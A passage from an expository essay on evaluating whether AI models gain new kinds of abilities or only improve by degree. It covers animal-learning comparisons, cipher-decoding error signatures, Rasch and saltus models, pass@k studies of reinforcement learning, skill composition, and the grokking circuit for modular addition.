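| 3 | 84% | 67% | 93% |
| 4 | 87% | 53% | 93% |
| 5 | 84% | 51% | 93% |
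| 6 | 81% | 43% | 92% |

An evaluator who used only plausible sentences would have thought that Claude could follow six levels of nesting fairly well in one pass. Its results on the implausible sentences suggest that much of this success came from knowing what usually does what to whom. But the two sets also used different vocabulary, and strings of verbs such as "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared" may be hard to read for reasons other than their meaning.

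Accuracy declined gradually with depth, which counts against a table with a fixed limit. But part of the decline would appear in any system. When asked who acted on a given noun, a model that picks one of the other nouns at random is always right with one nested clause, but only one time in six with six. Deeper sentences are also longer. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) trained small transformers on an artificial language of nested parentheses to separate the effects of length and depth, and found that depth caused more trouble. In an informal arithmetic test, GPT-5.1 Instant solved long flat expressions but struggled with a shorter one nested seven deep.

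Human performance did not provide a clear standard. Madhusudan and colleagues tested 24 volunteers on sentences with up to four nested clauses. As nesting increased, accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83% to 67% and then 39%, before rising to 72%. The final rise may be due to an easier sentence, since each level had one sentence and three people answered questions about it.

### Training and extra steps

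How much training a model needs for each new level of nesting is better evidence of how it handles nesting than its score at any one depth. An experimenter could train copies of a model up to depths 4, 5 and 6, and record how many examples each needs to master the next level. With three bracket types, a model that memorizes a table of cases needs about three times as many examples for each added level, while a model that has learned the rule should need few or none. This works best with an invented language, because pre-training gives a model an unknown amount of practice with nesting. Deeply nested clauses are rare in English, but computer code is full of nested brackets.

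Giving a failing model extra steps can show whether it lacks the procedure or only the working space to carry it out. Written reasoning raised Claude's accuracy at six levels of nesting from 43% to 92% and almost removed the effect of depth. Since the model itself didn't change, it must already have been able to work through the nesting one clause at a time. Its failure in one pass is therefore a threshold difference, because more working space was enough to overcome it.

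Written reasoning did not always help, and it lowered Claude's accuracy from 95% to 83% on medium-difficulty questions about implausible sentences with a single nested clause. While reasoning, some models abandoned a correct count of the people or things in a sentence, and Gemini sometimes rejected a correct reading because the reading made no sense. When written reasoning doesn't help, an evaluator therefore has to read it before concluding that the model lacks the procedure.

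## Comparing patterns of success and error

Suppose two pupils each get 60 of 100 sums right. Ana has never learned to carry, so she gets the 40 sums that need carrying wrong and the rest right. Ben can carry but is careless, and he makes mistakes on both types of sum. A teacher could tell from their answers that they need different help. An evaluator can compare AI systems in the same way, by checking which questions each one gets right and what its wrong answers look like. The bracket experiments used this method on a single task, but it works for any test with more than one type of question.

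Macphail set out the reasoning in his 1987 article *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*. If one species does worse than another on some problems but equally well on the rest, the problems it does worse on probably require a mechanism that the rest do not. If it does worse on every problem but can eventually solve them all, the difference more likely comes from some general mechanism that both species have.

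### Ratlike and fishlike learning

M. E. Bitterman, who had raised the problem of contextual variables, thought that counting trials or errors could not show whether species learn differently. He instead compared how the same changes to a task affected each species. In *The Evolution of Intelligence* (1965), he concluded that the differences between animals from fish to monkeys were qualitative.

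He sorted behaviour on two tasks into "ratlike" and "fishlike" patterns. In reversal learning, the experimenter keeps switching which of two choices earns food. Ratlike animals adjust faster with each switch, and fishlike animals don't. In probability learning, one colour, say red, earns food on a random 70% of trials and green on the other 30%. Fishlike animals match, choosing red about 70% of the time, so they are right on about 58% of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Ratlike animals maximise, choosing red almost every time, so they are right on about 70%.

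If each colour is rewarded half the time, every strategy scores 50%, so total scores don't distinguish between strategies. *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (Bitterman, 1975) describes how animals behaved in this situation. Goldfish chose between the colours at random, rats habitually chose one side, and two rhesus monkeys tended to avoid whichever colour had just been rewarded.

Even the share of choices can be the same for animals that follow different rules. If red pays on 70% of trials and green on the other 30%, a random matcher picks red at random 70% of the time and is right 58% of the time. An animal that always picks the colour that paid last time will have the same two percentages. The two differ on trials just after green has paid, when the random matcher picks green only 30% of the time and the other animal always does. Bitterman reports random matching in fish, turtles and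 pigeons, but never in rats or monkeys.

The patterns depended on the procedure as well as the species. Behrend and Bitterman (1961), in *Probability-Matching in the Fish*, trained African mouthbreeders to strike a black or a white target for food. After a wrong choice, the experimenters removed both targets and offered only the right one, so every trial ended with food. When one target was right on 70% of trials and the other on 30%, the fish chose the better target 68% of the time on average. When the experimenters stopped offering a second chance, the fish maximised. Turtles behaved like rats on spatial problems and like fish on visual ones. Bitterman later withdrew his claim that goldfish never improve at reversals.

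Behrend and Bitterman also note that, besides fish, people were the only animals known to match clearly. This doesn't mean people learn the way fish do, since more than one process can produce matching.

Bitterman had better evidence where one explanation predicted several results at once. Rats that had worked for bran mash, which they prefer, did worse when switched to sunflower seeds than rats that had received only seeds. Goldfish switched from 40 worms to four kept responding as quickly as before. Larger rewards in training also made rats give up sooner once the rewards stopped, but made goldfish and turtles persist longer. Both of the rats' reactions make sense if they expected a certain reward and were responding to the shortfall. An animal that forms such expectations should show both effects and one that doesn't should show neither, which matches Bitterman's results for rats and goldfish.

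The timing of errors can also show which cue an animal uses. *Reversal Learning in Rats (Rattus norvegicus) and Pigeons (Columba livia)* describes a task in which the rewarded choice switches once, halfway through each session. An animal that follows the latest result needs to make only one mistake, just after the switch. Pigeons start switching too early and also stick with the old choice too long, which suggests they judge the halfway point by time or by counting trials.

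### Ranking types of learning

Thomas (1980), in *Evolution of Intelligence*, proposed an eight-level scale that ranks species by the types of learning they can manage instead of by how fast they learn, which depends heavily on contextual variables. He argued that experimenters can fairly easily find conditions that suit one species, but may never find conditions that suit two species equally well.

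| Level | What the animal learns to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Habituation | Stop responding to a repeated stimulus |
| 2. Signal learning | React to a signal, as Pavlov's dogs did |
| 3. Stimulus-response learning | Make a precise response to a particular stimulus |
| 4. Chaining | Perform several such responses in order |
| 5. Concurrent discriminations | Keep several such responses apart at once |
| 6. Class concepts | Recognise new examples of a class, such as triangles, or pick the odd one out |
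| 7. Conjunctive, disjunctive and conditional concepts | Combine classes by "and", "or" or "if" |
| 8. Biconditional concepts | Combine classes by "if and only if" |

Thomas assumed that each level is a prerequisite for the next, although he was unsure about the lowest ones. This assumption is testable because only nine of the 256 possible combinations of passes and failures on the eight levels fit it, from failing every level to passing every level. A species that passed level 7 but failed level 5 would refute the order.

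By 1980, researchers had evidence that fish and reptiles could reach level 5, pigeons level 6, with classes such as "tree" and "person", and monkeys and apes level 7. Thomas found no conclusive evidence that any non-primate could learn the class concepts that require comparing objects, such as oddity or sameness. Pigeons later learned to judge sameness after experimenters trained them on enough pictures. A species' level is therefore only the highest type of learning anyone has demonstrated in it so far, so Macphail's objection to failed tests applies here too.

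### Looking for errors that only one process would make

An animal's score on a test doesn't show how it passed, because many different processes can produce the same behaviour. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) recommend looking for signatures, meaning errors, biases and limits that one candidate process would produce and the others would not. For example, pigeons that put groups of shapes in order of number do better when the numbers are further apart. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* treats this as a sign that they represent the numbers on an ordered scale, since separate memorised responses would not produce it.

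After learning to push down a small platform with their beaks to release food, some New Caledonian crows drop stones onto the platform when a tube puts it out of reach. They might understand that the platform needs a certain force, or they might have learned only that something has to touch it. Both explanations predict that they will drop stones, but only a crow that understands force should prefer heavy ones.

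Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, tested this with 12 wild-caught crows and two sets of blocks. The blocks were all the same size, but those in one set weighed 15 grams each and those in the other weighed 1 gram, too little to move the platform. One set was purple and the other pink, and the experimenters swapped the colours between two groups of birds. They first checked that the crows had no preference for handling either type. Each crow then pushed the platform with its beak 30 times before the experimenters added the tube and laid out five blocks of each weight.

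Only two crows dropped any blocks. One dropped a single light block and gave up. The other dropped 22 light blocks and 12 heavy ones over ten trials, so it was not favouring the heavy blocks, which were the ones that worked. Neilands and colleagues then trained the other 11 crows, including the one that had given up, to drop a stone down the tube. In a new test, these crows chose a heavy block first on 125 of 140 trials. Crows can therefore feel the difference in weight and hold back from the light blocks, so poor perception or self-control is unlikely to explain the earlier errors.

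The result suggests that the crow that kept dropping light blocks didn't understand force, but the evidence comes almost entirely from that one bird. The later success doesn't show that the trained crows understood force, because they may have learned only that heavy things work. Making an error that a process should prevent is stronger evidence against that process than avoiding the error is for it, because other processes may prevent the error too.

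### Four ways to decode a message

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, looked for signatures in language models using shift ciphers. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, so with a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. Decoding it means moving each letter back by the same number. A shift of 25 is as easy as a shift of 1 for a solver who realises that going back 25 letters is the same as going forward one. Each method of decoding should therefore produce a different pattern of accuracy.

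| Process | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Applying the rule exactly | 100% at every shift |
| Applying the rule with random slips | Falls as the shift approaches 13, then rises again |
| Recalling familiar ciphers | Highest at 13, the shift people use online to hide spoilers |
| Favouring likely words | Higher for common words than for nonsense strings |

The main tests used GPT-4 and 500 seven-letter strings, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", at all 25 shifts. Without writing out its steps, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. When it decoded one letter at a time, its average accuracy rose to 32%. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, peaked at 13 and recovered towards 25. GPT-4 also did better on common words, so the results contained signs of every process except exact use of the rule. Yet it was nearly perfect on an equivalent problem with numbers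 instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

With a shift of 20, a solver can go back 20 letters or forward 6, but GPT-4 sometimes went back 6, apparently mixing up the two methods. At a shift of 13, it decoded 70 of 100 common words correctly, but in 55 of those cases the letters in its working contained a mistake. For example, it might spell out S, T, A, Z and still answer "stay". It reached the right answer despite such a mistake for only 19 of 100 nonsense strings. An evaluator who checked only the final answers would have credited the letter-by-letter method for words that the model had partly guessed or remembered.

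*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports the same bias in longer messages. When models decoded these incorrectly, they tended to produce well-known sayings, and some of the incorrect answers contained words such as "decryption" that came from the instructions rather than the message.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It often scored much higher than earlier models, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Higher scores with the same bias suggest a difference of degree, at least in whatever process causes the bias. o1 may also use a process that earlier models lack, such as checking its own work. The tests don't rule this out, because OpenAI did not let users see the model's reasoning.

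High scores can also hide differences in how well a model handles common and rare versions of a task. At first o1 did about equally well on both, such as when sorting words alphabetically and in reverse. When McCoy and colleagues made the lists harder by using only words that began with "i", it did substantially better at ordinary sorting than at reverse sorting. o1 also scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. This problem is more pressing for newer models, which are close to full marks on many tests.

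### The Rasch model

Signature tests depend on someone thinking of the right error in advance. Statisticians who design school exams have a more general method, which starts from what scores should look like if people differ only in degree. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the best-known version in 1960. It gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty:

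P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Suppose a test has four sets of questions, with difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2.

| | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for ability 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 60% |
| Predicted for ability 2 | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 77% |
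| A model with a flat profile | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A model with more ability does better on every set, and the order of difficulty never changes. This loosens Thomas's scale by allowing that an able test-taker may sometimes fail an easy question. The flat model has the same average as a model of ability 1, but no single level of ability predicts its scores. It does worse than expected on the easy questions and better on the hard ones, so whatever makes questions hard for other models affects it differently.

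The evaluator needs enough questions to rule out chance. With 100 questions in each set, chance would almost never reduce an expected 88 correct answers to 60. With only five, a model that fits the scale perfectly would get three or fewer of the easiest questions right about 11% of the time.

Exam designers use the same idea to look for questions that work differently for different groups, a pattern they call differential item functioning. They match people from two groups on overall ability, then compare their success on one question. If boys and girls of equal ability differ on a maths problem about football, the problem may be measuring knowledge of football. An evaluator could make the same comparison between models that write out their reasoning and models that don't. For example, both groups might have ability 1 and the question difficulty 2. If one group succeeds 27% of the time and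 the other 73%, the question is two units easier for the second group.

This comparison can mislead because the ability estimates come from the same test. If half the questions become easier for one group, its estimated ability rises, and the other half will wrongly look harder for that group. The evaluator needs good reason to think that both groups approach at least some of the questions in the same way.

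### A model of stages

The psychologist Mark Wilson extended the Rasch model in 1989 to detect stages in children's development. He called his version saltus, the Latin for "leap". It assumes that each child is at one of several stages and that the questions fall into types. Within a stage, the Rasch model applies. Moving to a later stage makes every question of a certain type easier by the same amount, which the model adds to the child's advantage:

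P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty + shift)))

In the example above, suppose the two harder sets are sums that require carrying and the two easier sets are sums that don't. A child of ability 1 who learns to carry might gain a shift of 3 on the harder sets and none on the easier ones. Her expected scores change from 88%, 73%, 50% and 27% to 88%, 73%, 95% and 88%. Her average is now 86%, but a child who reached that average through greater ability alone would score about 98%, 94%, 85% and 68%. The saltus model uses such differences to estimate which stage each child is in.

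Saltus comes closer to capturing a difference in kind than a graph of total scores does, because it tests for a change that affects one type of question but not others. When repeated training runs fall into clusters, saltus could show whether the high-scoring copies had improved on one type of question or on everything. It would need many copies, and the evaluator would have to sort the questions into types beforehand. A shift still wouldn't show its cause, since extra memory that let a child keep track of carried digits could produce the same pattern as a new method.

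### Placing every AI model on one scale

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues used a statistical model related to the Rasch model to put AI systems on a single scale. Developers rarely test old and new systems on the same benchmarks, so raw scores are hard to compare across years. The researchers gave each system one number for capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The systems can all be linked because the sets of benchmarks they were tested on overlap.

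A scale like this assumes two models with the same capability should get the same score on every benchmark, and a more capable model should do better on all of them. The slopes allow some benchmarks to separate models more sharply than others, but they can't account for the flat model in the table, because a benchmark's slope is the same for every model.

An evaluator could look for a new kind of ability by fitting the scale to older models, placing a new model on it using half the benchmarks, and predicting the model's scores on the other half. If the new model beat its predictions only on benchmarks that require, say, spatial reasoning, a single number would no longer describe it adequately. Prediction errors scattered in both directions would more likely come from noise or unequal test conditions.

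A good fit is weaker evidence that nothing new has appeared, because a new method that helped equally with every benchmark would only raise the model's capability number. The scale also uses total scores, so it can't detect unusual profiles within a benchmark. If the four sets in the table formed one benchmark, the flat model and the model of ability 1 would both score 60%, and the scale couldn't distinguish them.

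Progress over time can also make a single scale seem to fit better than it does. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, so one number for "growth" would predict both quite accurately in a group aged 2 to 12. Among ten-year-olds it would predict very little, because height and vocabulary have different causes. AI models released over several years pose the same problem, since newer ones tend to be better at almost everything. A more demanding test is whether one number predicts the differences between models of about the same overall level.

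### False alarms

An unusual profile often reflects a model's training data. GPT-4 did well at a shift of 13 because people use that cipher online. If a developer added puzzle forums to the training data, the next model might show a new peak at 13, and an evaluator using saltus could mistake this for a new stage. Prabhakar and colleagues guarded against this problem by including in their analysis how often each shift occurs in a large sample of web text. A cipher has only 25 shifts to count, but for most abilities it is harder to measure how often examples appear.

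Prompts can change a profile too. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method of generating better instructions for models, which improved decoding most at the less common shifts. At a shift of 10, Llama 3.1 405B improved noticeably but GPT-4o got worse, often because it confused the positions of "s" and "t" in the alphabet. Profiles, like total scores, are therefore best compared using each model's best prompt.

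Chance also produces false alarms. Testing 1,000 questions at the usual 5% significance level will flag about 50 even if the two groups of models don't differ. Repeated runs of the same Pythia model disagreed on many individual questions, so two models' profiles should differ by more than those runs did before the evaluator looks for a cause.

The most direct way to test whether training data are the cause is to train the older model further on the newer model's data. If its profile then takes the same shape as the newer model's, the data are enough to explain the difference. If it doesn't, the evaluator has more reason to suspect a new method, though differences in size or other parts of training could still be responsible.

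## Sampling the earlier model many times

Asking the older model the same question many times doesn't change the model, as further training would. A language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has assigned, so its attempts can differ. If the older model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and the newer one solves it almost every time, later training may have made an existing ability reliable rather than added a new one.

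The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 0.001 of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. Evaluators don't know p, so to estimate the chance of success in k attempts, they sample a larger number, n, and calculate how often a random selection of k of them would include a correct one. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct, the estimate for 100 attempts is 10%.

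Lucky guesses also count as successes under this formula. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that printed random numbers in that range would have p = 0.001 on every problem, so with 1,000 attempts at each it would "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems set in a year. To exclude lucky guesses, an evaluator can check the reasoning behind correct answers, or use tasks with too many possible answers for guessing to work, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

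### What reinforcement learning adds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, used pass@k to study the form of reinforcement learning behind reasoning models such as o1. This training starts with a base model. The model attempts problems, a computer checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in successful attempts.

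Yue and colleagues compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. They tested the models on six maths benchmarks and ran similar comparisons on programming and on problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the maths benchmarks, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

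An invented example shows how the curves can cross. On a test of 100 problems, the base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving the rest. Training raises the chance to 90% on 60 of these 80 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20 of these. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 4% on average and the trained model 54%. The base model is ahead from about 28 attempts onwards, and with enough attempts it solves 80 problems while the trained model solves 60.

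The evidence that training adds no new solutions is stronger than the evidence that it removes old ones. When Yue and colleagues trained a Qwen model with six algorithms, its score on 821 unseen problems rose from 10% to between 24% and 28% on one attempt. At 256 attempts, the results were nearly the same: the base model solved 69.1% and the six trained versions solved between 67.0% and 69.7%. The loss was clearer when they trained three times as long with one of the algorithms, which lowered the model's 256-attempt score from 68.3% to 63.9%.

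On the 2024 AIME, the seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Random guessing could have produced totals like these, so Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning and read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions stayed ahead of the base model at every number of samples tested, which shows that pass@k can detect an added capability when there is one.

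*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes how Yue and colleagues counted successes and proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the written reasoning and the answer to be correct. The comparison between one base model and its trained version looked different under this measure, because the base model often reached correct answers by faulty reasoning. A small language model checked far more solutions than anyone could read by hand, but it may have made mistakes.

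Later work has examined where the gain on a single attempt comes from. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a small Qwen base model alongside its trained version on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the solutions, but when the two models favoured different next tokens, about 4% of the time, the researchers used the trained model's choice. The base model alone solved 10.0% of problems on one attempt, the trained model 19.3% and the mixture 18.4%.

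Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%. This one-word change recovered about a third of the gain from training, which looks more like elicitation than a new ability. The rest of the gain depended on later choices that the base model did not favour. Making the base model stick more closely to its most probable solutions gave no consistent gain on AIME, so training did more than exaggerate the base model's existing preferences.

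### Problems the base model never solved

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Yue's group, arguing that with long enough reinforcement learning, a model can solve problems that its base model fails on even with extensive sampling. Four of the ProRL researchers also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which found that after training, more problems went from having a correct solution to having none than the reverse. The two findings are compatible, since a model can gain a few problems while losing more. Longer training lowered the 256-attempt score in Yue's experiment, so training length alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

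Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary base language model has seen in training. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on invented rules for rewriting strings of letters. For example, one rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the base model never succeeded in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

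It did so by merging steps. With the two rules above, "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The trained model learned to go from "bae" to "a" directly. The researchers could check every step against the rules, and found that the model had accumulated such shortcuts and reused them. The result also held for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that simplified logic circuits. On seven of nine circuits, it correctly used one shortcut that training had never required.

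Abdulsalam and colleagues made problems harder by choosing ones whose step-by-step solutions were slightly too long for the token limit, so the base model might have solved them step by step with a higher limit. If so, the trained model had a new way to solve problems that the base model could already solve given enough tokens. A thousand extra attempts could not reveal this ability, because every attempt had the same limit.

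### Models that learn to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model that knows two operations can learn to apply one to the result of the other. They taught a Llama model 25 ways of changing a string of letters, such as removing repeated letters, and gave each a meaningless name so that the model could not guess what it did. The model practised them one at a time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them, telling it only whether each answer was right or wrong.

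The model's accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on combinations of three functions that it had not practised combining, and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. Further reinforcement learning on single functions did not help with longer combinations, and neither did training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the two-function problems. On combinations of five, the trained model's lead over the earlier one grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, the opposite of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. But the trained model's lead shrank with more attempts on the easier problems, which the earlier model could often solve.

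The second stage also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Before it, the model ignored the combination altogether in more than half of its answers to three-function problems, often by applying only one function. Afterward, it no longer made this mistake, and most of its errors came from applying a single function wrongly. The training also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned the basic arithmetic steps of Countdown.

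A similar experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) gave a different result. It used arithmetic problems in an invented number system. Reinforcement learning extended a model's skill to problems with three to five parts if the model had already seen solutions to two-part problems, but brought no improvement if it had seen only the individual parts.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers an explanation. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that turn up during training, so a model that never produces a correct combination has nothing to learn from. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits and adding three to the first digit. All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each. After the same reinforcement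 learning, two were still at zero, while the third, Google's Gemma, averaged 48%.

Qu then found that, before training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, it had six successes in 128,000 attempts, and a model with that success rate would have a 64% chance of no successes in the test's 9,600 attempts. The test score of zero before training therefore did not reveal a small but important difference between Gemma and the other two models. A hundred worked examples of combinations were enough for all three models to improve.

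This also brings the two camps' views closer together. Once training makes two-step solutions reliable, the model can occasionally produce three-step solutions, and training on those can lead to four-step solutions. Each stage strengthens something the model already did occasionally, but the original model might not have produced the final solutions in any realistic number of attempts. Qu concludes that there is no general answer to whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities, because it depends on which parts and which complete solutions the base model could already produce.

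### Is a combination a new kind of ability?

If a model could already do f and g, computing f(g(x)) is arguably not a new ability. An evaluator can get the right answer from the older model by asking it for g(x) and then asking it to apply f to the result. The evaluator only has to pass the result from one step to the next. Almost every ability also combines simpler ones. Yuan's 25 functions make 625 two-step sequences and 15,625 three-step ones, and calling each a separate kind of ability would repeat the fault that Economos found in Adler's definition.

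Those numbers also support the opposing view. A general procedure for combining functions would let a model handle new sequences without the thousands of lessons needed to learn them one by one. Yuan's model combined functions in pairings it had not practised and also handled longer sequences. More practice on single functions did not produce this skill.

The arguments are about different things. A particular combination is not a new kind of ability in a model that can already combine functions, but the procedure for combining them is new if the earlier model lacked it. One way to check whether it did is to estimate how many of its failures careless slips would explain. A model that gets single functions right 90% of the time should get 81% of two-function problems and 73% of three-function ones, if its slips are independent. The version of Yuan's model that practised only single functions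 reached about 90% on those but stayed below 25% on two and near zero on three, so it lacked something besides accuracy on single functions.

It is less clear whether the model lacked the procedure altogether, since it solved about 5% of three-function problems before any practice at combining functions. The procedure may also develop unevenly. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown could reuse partial solutions in arrangements they had never seen, but still had trouble with some arrangements no deeper than ones they had mastered.

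Qu suggests giving the earlier model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes. If it succeeds when told which step comes next, it was missing the ability to choose and order the steps. However, testing individual steps in isolation can mislead. Some of Qu's models added three to the first digit correctly within longer solutions but scored almost zero when asked to do only that, because they had never been trained on it alone.

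### Examples in the prompt

*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024), by Sheng Lu and colleagues, argues that most apparent emergent abilities come from in-context learning, together with what the model remembers and its knowledge of language. In-context learning means using examples in the prompt to work out what a task requires, without any change to the model's parameters. A larger model that suddenly passes a dozen tests may therefore have gained or improved one ability instead of gaining twelve.

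An obvious objection is that this leaves the question open, because in-context learning may itself be a new kind of ability if large models can learn from examples and small ones can't. In the experiment with swapped labels, only the largest models followed examples that contradicted the labels' usual meanings, which suggests at least a large difference in how models use a prompt. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that in-context learning need not improve abruptly.

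Lu's claim still makes the evaluator's job easier, because one underlying ability is simpler to investigate than a dozen. It also affects how to sample an older model. Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of both models' prompts to keep the comparison equal. Base models often need examples to produce answers in the right form, so their published scores may understate what they can do.

### How many attempts are enough?

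A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so it has some chance of producing any finite text, including a correct solution to any problem that has one. Yuan and colleagues point out that, with unlimited attempts, any reasonable model would in theory solve everything. Even a program that picked tokens at random from a list of 100,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer after about 10^50 attempts on average. If a nonzero chance of success were enough for a model to have an ability, every model would have every ability.

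In practice, sampling settings can reduce a solution's chance of appearing to exactly zero. Yue and colleagues, like many others, sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability at each step. A solution that depends on a token outside that set will never appear under that setting, but it may appear under another.

The evaluator therefore has to choose a cut-off that suits the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to predict what reinforcement learning can achieve, the cut-off should match the number of attempts that training will make, as Qu recommends. If it is to find out what a user could get from the older model, the cut-off should be the number of attempts the user can realistically run and check. Checking a long proof that someone has to read takes much more work than checking a program that comes with tests.

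If the earlier model fails all k attempts at a problem, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its chance of success is below about 3/k, so after 1,000 failures the true rate could still be one in 500. A model just below the cut-off also differs only in degree from one just above it. The comparison is most informative when the gap is very large, for example when the earlier model fails 100,000 times on a problem that the newer one usually solves on the first attempt, with both models given the same prompt, tools and limit on answer length.

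## Inspecting the mechanism inside the model

A model's answers give only indirect evidence of how it found them, no matter how many an evaluator samples. Researchers who have the model's parameters can look directly, by recording the activity inside the network while it works and changing any part of that activity. To test whether a jump is qualitative, they work out how the model computed its answers before and after the jump and check whether the procedure changed.

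Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for circuits, which are small sets of a model's parts that together perform a particular task. A part may contain information that the model never uses, so researchers change the part's activity and see whether the answer changes. They can switch the part off (ablation) or replace its activity with its activity on a different question (activation patching). If a model is adding 36 and 59, and a patch copied from 21 + 17 makes it answer 38, the patched part was carrying information about the sum.

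### A clock with 113 hours

The best-understood case is a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). The count returns to 0 after 112, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions.

It soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden generalisation after memorising "grokking". From the network's parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method it had learned:

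1. Turn each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle, and does the same for b.
2. Add the two angles with a rule from school trigonometry, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching rule for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other.

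Angles repeat after a full circle, so the return to 0 needs no separate step. With k = 1, however, the right answer would score only slightly higher than a wrong one, since an answer off by one would score 0.998. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies, and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

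The researchers then tested this account by altering the network. Removing the key frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. They also replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons with formulas taken from their description, and accuracy did not change. This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance, because the formulas worked in place of the neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of trigonometric procedure in a network that generates images, so the method isn't limited to one design.

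### The method formed before the score moved

Nanda and colleagues wanted progress measures, quantities that change steadily before a jump and are causally linked to it. They derived two from their description of the network. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its output, so it falls as the trigonometric method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when only the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers hardly depend on those frequencies, so excluded loss stays low while the network is memorising and rises once it relies on the trigonometric method.

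| Passes through the data | Scores | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training questions right, unseen ones mostly wrong | The network memorises and doesn't use the key frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | No visible change | The trigonometric method forms and gradually takes over on the training questions |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Accuracy on unseen questions jumps | The memorised answers disappear |

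The last stage happened because training penalised large parameters, and the trigonometric method works with smaller parameters than memorising does. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never generalised.

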